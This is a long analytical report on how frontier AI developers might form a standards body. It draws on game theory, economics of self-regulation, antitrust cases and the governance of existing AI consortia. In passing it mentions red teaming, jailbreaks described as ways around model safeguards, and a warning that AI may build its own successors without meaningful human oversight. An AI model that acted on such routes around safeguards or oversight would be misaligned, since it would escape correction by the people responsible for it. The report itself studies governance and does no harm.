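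A standards body would have an easier job in an assurance game. It would mainly have to supply trustworthy information, for example by sending outside testers to confirm that a rival's model is on hold. In a prisoner's dilemma this information is not enough, because a company would race even if it knew for certain that its rival was holding back.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether frontier developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Axios quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that the need to pace development is "in everyone's interest". A manager in an assurance game would believe this, but a manager in a prisoner's dilemma would have just as much reason to say it, because his company gains whenever its rivals hold back.

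### Penalties and repeated dealings

Companies can change the game with a contract that penalises whoever breaks it. Call the penalty F, and let q be the probability that someone detects and proves a breach. A company that races against a restrained rival then expects T − qF, so restraint pays if

qF ≥ T − R.

With the original payoffs, the right-hand side is 2. If inspectors catch one breach in four, q is 0.25 and the penalty must be at least 8, which is what a company earns from a round of joint restraint. If they catch nine in ten, a penalty of about 2.2 is enough.

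This condition deters a company from cheating a rival that keeps its word, but it doesn't stop two companies from breaking the rule together. When qF is 2, each expects 4 − 2 = 2 from racing alongside the other, and only 1 from holding back alone. For restraint to be the better choice whatever the rival does, qF must be at least 3, the larger of T − R and P − S. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the penalty must be at least 12.

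For a rule about public release, the chance of detecting a violation, q, is close to 1, because everyone can see a launch. It would be much lower for a rule about training or about a company's use of its own models, because both happen inside the company's data centres. The penalty, F, is also limited, because a member can resign if the penalty exceeds the value of its membership, unless it has agreed to something that still binds it afterwards, such as forfeiting a deposit. FINRA's members would lose more by resigning.

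Even without a contract, companies deal with each other repeatedly, and a breach today can cost a company its rival's restraint tomorrow. Suppose that both companies restrain themselves until one of them races, and that both race for ever after that. Let δ be the weight on the future, meaning how much a company values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Restraint in every round is worth R/(1 − δ). A breach is worth T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ) in total. Restraint is worth at least as much as a breach if

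δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the original payoffs, this is (10 − 8)/(10 − 4), or 1/3. That condition is easy to meet, because frontier developers release new models several times a year and few companies value profit a few months away at only a third of the same profit today. On these numbers, two developers could sustain restraint without a standards body, but they could also get stuck racing, since neither gains by stopping first.

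A standards body could still help by exposing breaches quickly. If a company can race for two rounds before its rival finds out, it gets the payoff of 10 twice, and is deterred only if it gives future payoffs a weight of at least 0.58.

### When one company might win everything

The condition is easy to meet only if T is not much larger than R. Some people in AI expect T to be much larger, because a model that can do AI research could help its owner build the next one faster and stay ahead permanently. If T is 20, the required weight on the future rises to (20 − 8)/(20 − 4), or 3/4. As T grows further, the required weight approaches 1, which a company can meet only if it doesn't discount the future at all.

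Companies that believe the winner takes all also give less weight to the future. A company that expects the contest to end soon has few later rounds in which it could lose the benefits of mutual restraint. If both companies knew which round would be the last, neither would hold back in any round. Both would race in the last round because nobody could punish a breach in it. They would then have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and so on back to the first.

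The belief can have this effect even if it is false. Axios reports that in June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, and warned that AI may be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. That forecast is one of the strongest reasons for a common limit, but it also makes racing more tempting for anyone who accepts it. However, Axios also describes freely downloadable Chinese models as closing the gap with the leaders, which suggests that a lead may not last. A developer that expects to lose its lead within months has less to gain from breaking an agreement.

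Chinese developers also matter because they would be outside the agreement, as would Meta under the reported plans for SAFA. Suppose that when A and B both hold back, an outsider wins enough of their customers to lower each one's payoff, R, from 8 to 5. The gain from breaking the agreement then rises from 2 to 5. If the outsider lowers R by more than 4, A and B would each do worse by both holding back than by racing each other, so they have no reason to sign.

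The outsider affects the conditions for restraint only through the extra customers it takes when the members hold back. If it took the same number whatever they did, every payoff would fall equally and those conditions would not change. A two-week delay might lose hardly any customers to Meta, while a year's delay could lose a great many, so members of a partial agreement can keep to short delays much more easily than long ones.

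| Case | Gain from breaking the agreement (T − R) | Smallest penalty that deters a breach, if inspectors catch one in four | Smallest weight on the future, without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 2 | 8 | 1/3 |
| An outsider costs each restrained company 3 (R = 5) | 5 | 20 | 5/6 |
| Racing alone wins a much larger prize (T = 20) | 12 | 48 | 3/4 |

The two developers in the game are also identical. In reality, some developers are ahead of others, and a general pause preserves the leader's advantage while those behind give up their chance to overtake. A rule that applies only above a capability threshold, as SAFA's reportedly would, restrains the leader first and gives the others time to catch up. Companies that agree that some limit is needed may therefore disagree strongly about which one, and each would prefer the one that hurts its rivals more.

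### How strict a rule would the members write?

A standards body also has to decide how demanding its rule should be. It can choose a test that nearly every model passes or one that many fail.

In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), the economist Hayne Leland studied markets in which sellers know the quality of what they offer and buyers don't. Buyers will therefore pay only for average quality, so the best sellers leave to earn more elsewhere and the average falls. Leland found that a minimum standard, which shuts out the worst sellers, would raise welfare in several cases, though it is generally not the best possible remedy. He also concluded that a profession allowed to set its own minimum would probably set it too high, because excluding sellers reduces competition and lets the rest charge more.

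According to the blog Healthcare Economist's summary of the model, a profession may set its standard too high or too low, so Leland's result is better read as a tendency than as a law. The blog also says Leland thought that certification, which can inform buyers without barring anyone from the market, would probably work better than licensing.

In Leland's result, a high minimum standard pays the profession because other people fail to meet it, so the result doesn't imply that SAFA would be strict about its founders' own models. Frontier developers could well write demanding rules that they already meet and a start-up can't, which economists call raising rivals' costs. A rule that held back their own models wouldn't give them that advantage. Leland also assumes that buyers want quality and will pay for it, but some of the gravest harms from a frontier model, such as an attack on a hospital's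 computers, would fall on people who never bought it.

Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, modeled how the owner of a technology chooses a certifier, from strict to lenient. The certifier studies the technology and decides whether to endorse it, and may first demand concessions such as a lower price. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A strict certifier is more likely to refuse, but users put more trust in its approval. If users won't adopt the technology without an endorsement, the owner does best with the most lenient certifier whose endorsement they still trust.

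That can be very lenient, as an example without concessions shows. Suppose that a product's hidden quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10, and that users benefit only if it is above 2. A certifier that cared only about users would approve the best 40% of products. But users see only the endorsement, so they judge by the average endorsed product. If a certifier approves everything above −6, that average is exactly 2, and users are just willing to adopt. The owner picks this certifier, which approves 80% of products, and half of the approved products leave users worse off.

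The certifier's leniency depends on how attractive the product is. If users benefited only from quality above 6, the certifier would have to refuse everything below 2 to keep their trust. If they benefited from anything above 0, the average product would satisfy them, so the owner would need no certifier. Lerner and Tirole found that owners of more attractive technologies choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users.

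*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) tested an earlier version of the model on nearly 60 standards bodies. As the model predicts, bodies that leaned towards technology owners asked them for fewer concessions over their patents. The pattern was weaker in fields with few standards bodies. Chiao and colleagues explain that a body with little competition can set its own terms, so even an owner-friendly one may demand a lot, while a user-friendly one may demand little to attract the owners of the strongest technologies. Two of the three economists were testing their own theory, and patent terms are quite different from safety rules, but the result at least suggests that the model describes real standards bodies.

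SAFA's founders would design their own certifier, so they would not need to search for a lenient one. The model predicts that they would make it just strict enough for users to trust. That might not be strict, since a huge number of people already use the founders' AI models without a certificate. Banks, insurers and governments are warier, and their demands could raise the standard. Even an independent board would be tempted to ask little of the leading developers, because membership would be voluntary and they could leave.

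The prediction of leniency also depends on how prices are set. In *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, Gill and Sgroi (2011) model a company that sets its price after the public learns the result of a test. Passing a very tough test then lets the company charge much more, and cutting the price reduces the loss from failing. They found that the company always chooses either the toughest test available or the softest. It chooses the toughest when buyers start out doubtful and can learn little about the product for themselves, and the softest when they can judge it well.

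Both conditions hold in part for frontier AI. Users soon find out whether a model writes good code, but they learn almost nothing from using it about whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Customers worried about such dangers might pay extra for a model that had passed a strict test. Most customers probably wouldn't, because a model that had failed would write the same code.

### Strict rules and light policing

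A body can also write a strict rule and seldom check whether members follow it. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models this choice for self-regulatory organisations that police fraud, such as the NASD. In a simple version of the model, a customer gives an agent money to invest, and only the agent sees the result. The agent can report a poor result when the true one was good, and keep the difference. The organisation acts in the interest of its members, the agents, when it decides how often to investigate and what penalties to impose. The agents then compete for customers.

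Fewer investigations can raise the agents' income even if none of them cheats. Suppose an investment returns either 100 or 50. A dishonest agent can report 50 when it returned 100 and keep the difference, but has to give the money back if caught. If the organisation investigates 80% of the reports of a poor result, lying earns the agent 10 on average, so a customer can make honesty worthwhile by letting the agent keep 10 when the result is good. If the organisation investigates only 20%, lying earns 40 on average, and the customer has to offer 40. Competition between agents does not lower this reward, because no agent can credibly promise to be honest for less.

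DeMarzo and colleagues found that an organisation run for its members investigates less often than customers would choose. Their earlier paper, *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (2000), also finds that such an organisation sets lower penalties, and that it might even investigate less often if the cost of investigating fell. If the members are indifferent to risk, controlling enforcement is worth as much to them as acting together as a monopoly.

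Leland's profession sets its standards too high and this organisation polices its members too lightly, but both choices raise members' income. High standards keep competitors out, and light policing protects the earnings of existing members. The founders of an AI standards body could want both costly requirements for newcomers and few inspections of themselves.

The result changes when a government can investigate as well. In the model, government investigations cost more, and customers pay for them. If the organisation does too little, the government makes up the shortfall, so the members can't benefit from lax enforcement. The organisation therefore raises its enforcement just enough that the government never investigates.

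This depends on what the government can see. In *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, van Koten (2018) changed the model so that the organisation could announce frequent investigations and then carry out fewer. The model then predicts that it will carry out none and leave all investigating to the government. His laboratory experiments with human participants supported this prediction. He suggests a fairly light remedy, in which an outside authority checks whether the organisation carries out the investigations it announced and penalises it if not.

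The cost assumption fits frontier AI well, since developers know their own models better than any agency does. The assumption about visible enforcement does not, because a government could read SAFA's testing rules much more easily than it could tell how hard the testers had tried to make a model misbehave. The reported plan gives nobody the job of checking this. SAFA is therefore probably closer to the version of the theoretical model without a government, in which enforcement is lax.

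DeMarzo and colleagues also found that the organisation enforces its rules more strictly as customers get better alternatives to its members. In the two-developer game, an outsider instead makes restraint harder, because the harm falls on people who aren't the developers' customers. A cheated investor takes his money elsewhere, so the organisation has to reassure him. A business that uses a model for its accounts loses nothing if the same model helps a stranger attack a power grid, and it may well switch to an outsider that releases sooner. Competition therefore encourages a body to protect its members' customers but gives it little reason to protect everyone else.

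### Why founders might still want strict rules

Companies sometimes go further than the law requires. Innes and Sam (2008) list several motives for voluntary cuts in pollution, including avoiding future liability, deterring boycotts and lobbying, and reducing government inspections. Some of these motives apply to AI, as do others specific to it.

One reason for rival companies to limit their own products is that they share a reputation. If one developer's model causes a disaster, customers and legislators may turn against all developers, much as nuclear operators feared after the Three Mile Island accident. Each developer therefore has a reason to want its rivals under a strict rule, and it may have to accept the same rule to get it. It has less reason to limit itself, because it bears only part of the damage its own conduct does to the industry's reputation.

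A standards body can even make a bad reputation less damaging to its members. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, found that investigations by a self-regulatory organisation can crowd out the penalties that customers would otherwise impose on agents with a bad record. Members may gain at their customers' expense. A SAFA certificate might similarly reassure a bank that would otherwise have dropped a developer after a serious incident.

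Liability works like the penalty F, except that a court imposes it and a company can't escape it by resigning. If racing alone carries a 10% chance of an accident for which the developer must pay 20, its expected payoff falls from 10 to 8, and it no longer gains by racing against a restrained rival. But a court can collect no more than a company's assets and insurance, so if a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a developer, one ten times as bad would cost it nothing more. Victims may also be unable to prove which model an attacker used.

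In US negligence cases, following industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, although a court may find a whole industry careless. Developers that fear lawsuits therefore have a good reason to adopt a common standard and keep proof that they met it. They also have a reason to keep the standard modest, since a plaintiff could use a demanding one against any member that fell short.

Companies may also restrain themselves to prevent a harsher law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2000, quotes a technical director of the US home appliance makers' association as saying that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government". The paper models this idea as a game about pollution. Companies first choose how much to cut their emissions voluntarily. The public sees this and decides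 whether to spend time and money organising and lobbying for a law. If it does, the companies lobby against the law, and the outcome depends on the pressure from each side. The companies then produce and sell their goods.

Companies can offer less than a law would require because getting the law passed costs the public money. If a law would be worth 10 to the public and passing it would cost 4, voluntary cuts worth roughly 6 are enough to stop the campaign. As lobbying becomes cheaper, companies have to offer more. They offer nothing if lobbying costs so much that the public would never try, and they may also offer nothing if it becomes very cheap, because cuts large enough to stop the campaign would then cost them more than fighting it.

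The model offers some support for industry bodies. When each company acts alone, some leave the cuts to others and still benefit from the weaker law that results. Maxwell and colleagues show that companies acting together can sometimes head off a law when companies acting separately could not. Both companies and the public can then be better off than after a fight over legislation, because neither side has to pay for one. This result holds only if each side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other's works. The comparison is between voluntary limits and the law that lobbying would have produced, which in the model is weaker than the ideal law.

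The evidence comes from American factories, whose releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation limited them. Maxwell and colleagues took higher membership in conservation groups as a sign of a greater threat of regulation. States with more members per head had lower releases for each dollar of goods shipped. After the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies in 1991 to cut releases of the 17 chemicals voluntarily, those releases fell by 42% in three years, compared with 22% for other chemicals that companies had to report.

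The threat of regulation is not the only plausible cause of the fall. A law had just forced companies to report their releases, and the agency published the figures from 1989, so embarrassment may explain part of it. There were no comparable figures from before the law to test this. States with many conservationists may also differ in other ways that the statistics did not capture.

The model assumes that voluntary limits are binding, as when a factory installs cleaner equipment and can't easily go back. But a developer can rewrite its safety policy as soon as the threat of a law has passed, and a member of SAFA could vote for a weaker rule or leave. A limit that is hard to undo, such as a long-term contract giving outside testers access to the developer's AI models, would fit the assumption better.

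The threat must also be credible. Public alarm after the attack on Hugging Face strengthened it in 2026, but the White House's retreat from its draft orders weakened it. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that voluntary agreements between governments and companies may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out stronger ones. SAFA looks more like this kind of tool, since it reportedly took the place of an official regulator. If so, the founders have some reason to act, but little reason to do much more than calm the public.

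Fear of the technology itself could have a larger effect, because lobbying and legal work can't remove the danger. If, under the original payoffs, each developer that races adds a 10% chance of an accident in which each company loses 20, racing alone brings 10 − 2 = 8, the same as joint restraint. If the added risk is between 10% and 15%, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Above 15%, restraint is better whatever the rival does.

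These thresholds assume that a second racer adds as much danger as the first. Many people in AI suspect that a dangerous system will appear whether or not their own company builds it. If they're right, a developer that expects its rival to race can't make itself safer by stopping. Racing is then the better choice however great the danger, which is why people who sincerely fear the technology can keep building it.

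A developer's decision to limit its products depends on how risky it thinks its own model is. A company that thinks its own work is careful and its rival's is reckless will still prefer to race, and may even feel a duty to win. Axios reports that US laboratories fear losing the lead to China, which can have the same effect. A credible outside test could change a developer's mind if it found dangers in the developer's model that its staff had missed.

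## How do founding companies keep control of a standards body?

Founding companies write the body's charter before anyone else joins, so they decide who sits on the board, what a vote costs, who runs the staff and which companies the rules cover. Founders that would lose money under a strict rule therefore rarely need to argue against it in public. At the Agentic AI Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, member companies hold most of these powers, although the Agentic AI Foundation leaves technical decisions to the people who maintain each project. Accredited standards developers aim to keep each interest group to a minority of the seats, which makes it harder for one group to take control, but companies have found ways around this limit.

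### Seats and what they cost

The Agentic AI Foundation charges Platinum members $350,000 each, or $370,000 if they don't already belong to the Linux Foundation, and guarantees each a seat on its Governing Board. The tier has only eight places, all of them taken. Gold members pay $200,000 and share a single board seat, for which each can nominate a candidate. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $95,000, depending mainly on headcount, and can nominate people for committees. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free but have no vote.

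The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page listed eight people in July 2026. Seven came from Platinum companies, including the chair, from Amazon Web Services, and the treasurer, from Google. The eighth, from Shopify, represented the Gold members. Block was entitled to a ninth seat, but the page listed nobody from Block.

Fees don't explain how the seats are distributed. The eight Platinum members pay $350,000 each, or $2.8 million in total. The technology news site The Stack counted 18 Gold members at the launch, and *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) named 18 more. At the list price, those 36 companies pay $7.2 million, more than two and a half times as much, but share one seat. The Platinum fee is trivial for a company of Google's size, and a newcomer can't buy a Platinum seat at any price.

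Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are entitled to three of the nine seats, so they can't win a vote on their own. They would have five votes if Microsoft and Amazon joined them. Both also build large models, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. Bloomberg, Block and Cloudflare mostly build on other companies' models and may well want different things.

The Agentic AI Foundation's board decides on strategic investments, the budget, member recruitment and the approval of new projects, according to the Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). The board also appointed the Technical Committee, and the foundation lists Anthropic as its chair and Microsoft as its co-chair. A new project needs votes from at least five of the committee's eight members before it goes to the board for final approval. The board's approval adds little independent scrutiny,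 because the same eight companies sit on both bodies. But the committee records its meetings and lets anyone attend.

The Linux Foundation's rules don't require this arrangement. Another Linux Foundation body, the Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance, works on encryption that quantum computers can't break. Its *TAC Charter* gives the top-tier companies at most seven votes on the technical committee, and adds an academic or research member and representatives of the technical projects.

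The Frontier Model Forum has a simpler structure. Its *Our mission* page describes an operating board of representatives from its member companies, with no seats for anyone else. *Our purpose* records that the Forum's launch announcement promised an Advisory Board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" to help guide its strategy. The Forum was still promising a global advisory board in 2024, but its mission page no longer mentions one. Advisers would have had no vote, though they could have objected publicly when the members ignored them. The Forum's structure would be a poor model for a body that claimed to be a regulator, but the Forum doesn't claim to be one and is registered in the tax category for trade associations.

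### The director and the budget

The first director of a new body hires its staff and sets its working practices. The Forum's four founding companies chose Chris Meserole, an AI policy researcher from the Brookings Institution, in October 2023. The Agentic AI Foundation's executive director, Mazin Gilbert, was an engineering director at Google, and its chief technology officer, Manik Surtani, was head of open source at Block.

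A director who used to work for a founding company won't necessarily favour it, and few people without industry experience could do the job. A director's background probably matters less than the board's power over him once he is appointed. If he wants to publish an embarrassing test result, the company it would embarrass may be on the board.

Founders who control the budget can weaken a rule more quietly. Suppose SAFA adopted a test that needs two months of expert work and a lot of computing time for each model. The founders could keep the test as an official requirement but pay for only a two-week version. The Frontier Model Forum's staff likewise have no independent source of money for work that the members don't want.

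### Scope and contributed technology

For membership purposes, the Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer a few months behind the leaders can therefore qualify. The Forum says it made the definition broad so that more companies could contribute to its work.

A broad definition has little downside for the founders if the body mainly shares research. If the body has binding rules, a broad definition could raise smaller rivals' costs, while a narrow one would let close rivals release models without testing them. The choice of measurements also affects which models are covered. The Forum's definition allows either ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities, so a model that is excellent at coding but weak in biology could meet one threshold and miss the other.

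Founders also shape a body through the technology they give it. Anthropic's rivals were already using MCP when Anthropic donated it, so later members inherited a basic design that one company had chosen. If one of SAFA's founders donated its safety tests, the others would inherit that founder's view of which dangers matter. The founder's models would also have a head start, since its engineers would have been using the tests for years.

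Anthropic gave up some control of the Model Context Protocol. The Linux Foundation holds the trademarks, and it told The Stack that "no single member can steer things unilaterally". The Agentic AI Foundation's board has no say over the protocol's technical direction. The protocol's governance rules give technical roles to individuals rather than companies, and reserve no seat for any company. The Core Maintainers, who vote on changes to the specification, include Nick Cooper of OpenAI. The licence also lets anyone who dislikes the protocol's direction copy it and develop it separately.

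Two Lead Maintainers, one of whom is David Soria Parra of Anthropic, can veto any decision. They also appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, so nobody else can start a reform that would reduce their power. Two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and a Linux Foundation company must both approve any change they propose.

Separate technical governance limits founders' control, but it would work less well for safety. Most companies on the board can accept any message format the MCP engineers choose. The pass mark on a safety test could block one of those companies' product launches, so the board would have a strong reason to interfere, and the founders' engineers would be making decisions that affect their employers' revenue. The freedom to copy the work and leave protects a protocol's users, but it would also let a developer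 escape a safety rule.

### Admission, and a precedent from counter-terrorism

Founders that control admission can keep out companies that would vote against them. The Frontier Model Forum has a fairly precise technical criterion for members, but it also asks for "a proven commitment to AI safety", which leaves more room for judgement. Being refused matters little if a body only holds workshops, but it would matter a lot if customers came to expect membership, which is one reason SAFA's undecided membership terms are important.

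Rival technology companies have used similar powers in the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017 to keep terrorist material off their platforms. Its best-known tool is a shared database of digital fingerprints, which lets one company recognise an image or video that another has already identified. After the Christchurch attack of 2019, which the gunman streamed live on Facebook, the founders turned the forum into an independent organisation.

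The founders kept seats on the operating board, which controls the budget and appoints the executive director. Governments and civil society groups got seats on an advisory committee. The first executive director, Nicholas Rasmussen, came from outside the technology industry and had run the US National Counterterrorism Center, but the companies still controlled the board after his appointment.

In 2024 WIRED reported that TikTok, a direct competitor of several founders, had applied to join and had not been admitted. There may have been a good security reason, since members get access to sensitive shared information and many people in Washington distrusted TikTok because of its Chinese owner. But an outsider can't easily tell a security objection from a commercial one when the applicant's competitors help make the decision. An independent admissions panel that published its reasons would at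 least have made the refusal easier to judge.

### The accredited route

ANSI restricts the share of votes that any one interest category can hold. An interest category is a group with a similar stake in the outcome, such as manufacturers, users or regulators. Under the traditional criteria in ANSI (2021), no category makes up more than a third of a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority of one that writes other standards.

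These limits are less strict than they sound. ANSI's auditors may ask a standards developer for evidence that it tried to recruit the missing groups, which suggests that a serious effort helps its case even if it doesn't meet the limits. The rules of AARST, a consortium that writes standards for radon (a radioactive gas that collects in buildings), similarly say that no category "should" exceed a third (AARST, 2026). AARST also discloses each voter's affiliation and any sponsors on request. Such disclosure would be very useful for AI standards, because a consultant or professor on a committee may depend on an AI developer for income or computing power.

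*OMB Circular A-119* (2016), from the Office of Management and Budget, tells federal agencies how to use private standards. It defines a voluntary consensus body by conditions that closely resemble ANSI's. One is due process, which requires enough time to review drafts and full access to other participants' objections, according to the wording in Walls & Ceilings' *Alternatives to LEED*. The circular also requires that no single interest dominate, but it sets no numerical limit. The standards developer ASTM explains that agencies should check for these qualities before they adopt a standard. A consortium with a closed top tier would have trouble showing balance, although agencies may still use a standard from a body that doesn't meet the definition.

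A company can also challenge a body's claim to be balanced. NSS Labs, which tested security software, sued the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members included makers of that software (Contreras 2019). AMTSO argued that it qualified for the gentler antitrust treatment that a 2004 law gives to open and balanced standards developers. The US Justice Department asked the court not to dismiss the claims on that basis, because the facts about whether AMTSO qualified were in dispute. If frontier developers wrote the rules for testing their own models, their body could face the same challenge.

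Suppose a consortium and an accredited standards body each have a 12-member committee voting on a rule that bars the release of any model that fails a test. Approval takes two-thirds of the votes, or eight. In the consortium, frontier developers hold ten seats, lower-paying members hold one and an academic holds one, which gives outsiders a slightly larger share than they have on the Agentic AI Foundation's board. In the accredited body, developers hold as many seats as the traditional balance limits allow.

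| | Consortium | Accredited body, safety standard | Accredited body, other standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' seats | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Other seats | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Outside votes developers need to pass their own rule | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Outside votes developers need to block a rule they all oppose | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the consortium, the developers can pass a weak rule on their own, and a strict one passes only if at least six of them agree. In the accredited body, they need four allies to pass a weak safety rule but only one, a customer or an academic, to block a strict one. Balance among voters is therefore much better at stopping developers from writing their own rules than at getting a strict rule adopted.

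The table also shows why definitions matter in an accredited body. If the committee classifies a test of AI agents as a performance standard rather than a safety standard, the developers can hold six seats, enough to block it without allies. They could also gain votes if the committee counted Microsoft or Amazon as a customer, even though both companies have invested in the developers.

### How companies get around the rules

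In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered a vote on the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt into law. The code allowed steel tubing for electrical wires, and Indian Head wanted it to allow plastic tubing too. A specialist panel of the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the code, approved the change, and the proposal went to the association's 1980 annual meeting.

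Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic tubing. Allied Tube, the largest US producer of steel tubing, recruited 155 of them, including sales agents, employees from divisions that sold no electrical products, and the wife of a sales director. The companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. When Indian Head appealed within the association, officials found that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but hadn't broken them. The Supreme Court upheld Allied Tube's liability under antitrust law.

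A limit on committee seats would not have helped, because the specialist panel had already made its decision and the steel companies went around it. The same tactic could work in an AI body that let every paying member vote on a committee's draft. Frontier developers have thousands of employees, contractors and business partners who could join and vote, and $100,000 would be very little to spend to avoid a delayed launch.

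*ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a boiler safety code and did not involve a packed vote. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes the code, which includes a rule about devices that cut off the fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. Hydrolevel began to sell one with a time delay, and in 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

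A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the rule. He and the subcommittee's chairman planned a letter asking whether a cutoff with a time delay was acceptable. McDonnell & Miller sent the letter, and ASME's staff passed it to the chairman, who wrote a reply implying that such devices were unsafe. The reply went out on ASME's stationery without a vote of the full committee, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's time-delay cutoff. The Supreme Court held ASME liable even though the society had gained nothing from the scheme.

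An AI safety rule would need constant interpretation. If developers must test every "new model", someone has to decide whether that includes a modest update or a version that only the developer's own staff can use. A committee officer with ties to a founding company could exempt a release by email. Balancing the committee's membership might not prevent this, because the other members might never see the email. It would be much harder if officers had to publish their rulings with reasons and could not decide questions that affect their employers.

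Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, run a joint committee that is writing the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act, and its membership is weighted towards industry. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. EU law requires the standards organisations to encourage participation by small businesses, consumers and other social groups, but it doesn't cap industry's share.

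The count is a weaker guide to votes than it seems, because national standards bodies cast the formal votes on European standards. The European Commission must also accept each standard. But these checks come after the participants have settled most of the wording, and unpaid volunteers from small charities can't attend as many drafting meetings as a large company's standards staff.

The companies on the committee don't all want the same rules. A manufacturer that builds a frontier model into a medical device may want strict rules for the model's developer, so that the manufacturer doesn't have to do all the testing itself. Corporate Europe Observatory's figure groups the manufacturer with the developer, although they could easily vote on opposite sides on a safety constraint.

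## What have the existing AI bodies required of their own founders?

Four AI standards bodies have published enough to show whether their founders have used their votes to limit themselves: the Frontier Model Forum, the Agentic AI Foundation, MLCommons and C2PA. By early December 2026, none had adopted a safety constraint. They had written useful definitions, tests and technical formats, and a few of these impose real duties.

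### The Frontier Model Forum's reports

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports published between October 2023 and July 2026. The first brief explained red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The technical reports deal with "frontier AI frameworks", the documents in which each developer states which extreme dangers it tests for and how it will respond to them. The five reports cover tests for dangerous capabilities (April 2025), thresholds and safeguards (both June 2025), assessments by outsiders (August 2025) and cyberattacks (February 2026).

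The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) comes closest to addressing when a developer should hold back. It describes two thresholds in sequence. A model crosses the first, an "enabling capability" threshold, when it gains an ability, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, that could allow extreme harm without further safeguards. The developer then tests the model more thoroughly and strengthens its safeguards. At the second threshold, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or train it further. This decision can stop a release, but each member sets its own threshold and judges its own model.

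Members also measure risk from different starting points. A developer can compare its model with what was available at a fixed date, such as 2023, or with what is available when the model is ready. The second method allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If a developer won't release a model that raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by two percentage points, ten models in a row that each add one point would all pass, even though together they raise the chance by ten points.

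A fixed date avoids this problem, but the Forum warns that it "could handicap development if other actors proceed with less stringent safeguards". It adds that developers may be unable to keep to a fixed standard unless the whole industry does. At the time, the frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all allowed them to relax some safeguards if a rival went ahead with weaker ones. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and it is a good argument for a common rule. The Forum was well placed to draft one, since all six of its members had a framework, but it left the choice of starting point open.

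Eight months later, the Frontier Model Forum compared its members' rules for cyber risks. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports growing agreement on two warning signs: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can conduct an attack from start to finish without human help. But the Forum printed the members' thresholds side by side and did not merge them into one.

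These differences could affect whether a model is released. Amazon's threshold covers a model that helps a moderately skilled person find new, high-value flaws in software and automate attacks on them. Meta's threshold for new flaws covers only a model that exploits them in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them. A model that found serious flaws in a little-known program for running factories could therefore cross Amazon's threshold but none of Meta's. Several members also limit their thresholds to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help. The Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what these words mean, and that this may make their safety benchmarks hard to compare.

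Members don't share a set of tests either. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine public benchmarks that its members have cited in connection with cyber risk. Seven appear in only one member's documents, and none appears in all six members' documents. The list is incomplete, so the real overlap may be larger. Even on the same test, two developers can get different results, because one may give its model better hacking tools or put more effort into drawing out its abilities. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) had already described such differences and attributed them partly to cost and to how developers planned to use each model.

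The cyber report lists possible safeguards but says the list is not prescriptive. Measured against the four kinds of rule, the reports help build a shared testing method, and they make disclosure more useful by letting outsiders compare the members' promises in one place. None sets a common threshold at which a member must stop, and the Forum has published no scale of penalties. The only binding duties are the conditions of membership, such as publishing a framework, and these leave release decisions to each company.

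### Sharing information among members

In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed an agreement to share safety information with one another. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three subjects:

- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to steal or tamper with a model
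- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop weapons or acting with dangerous autonomy

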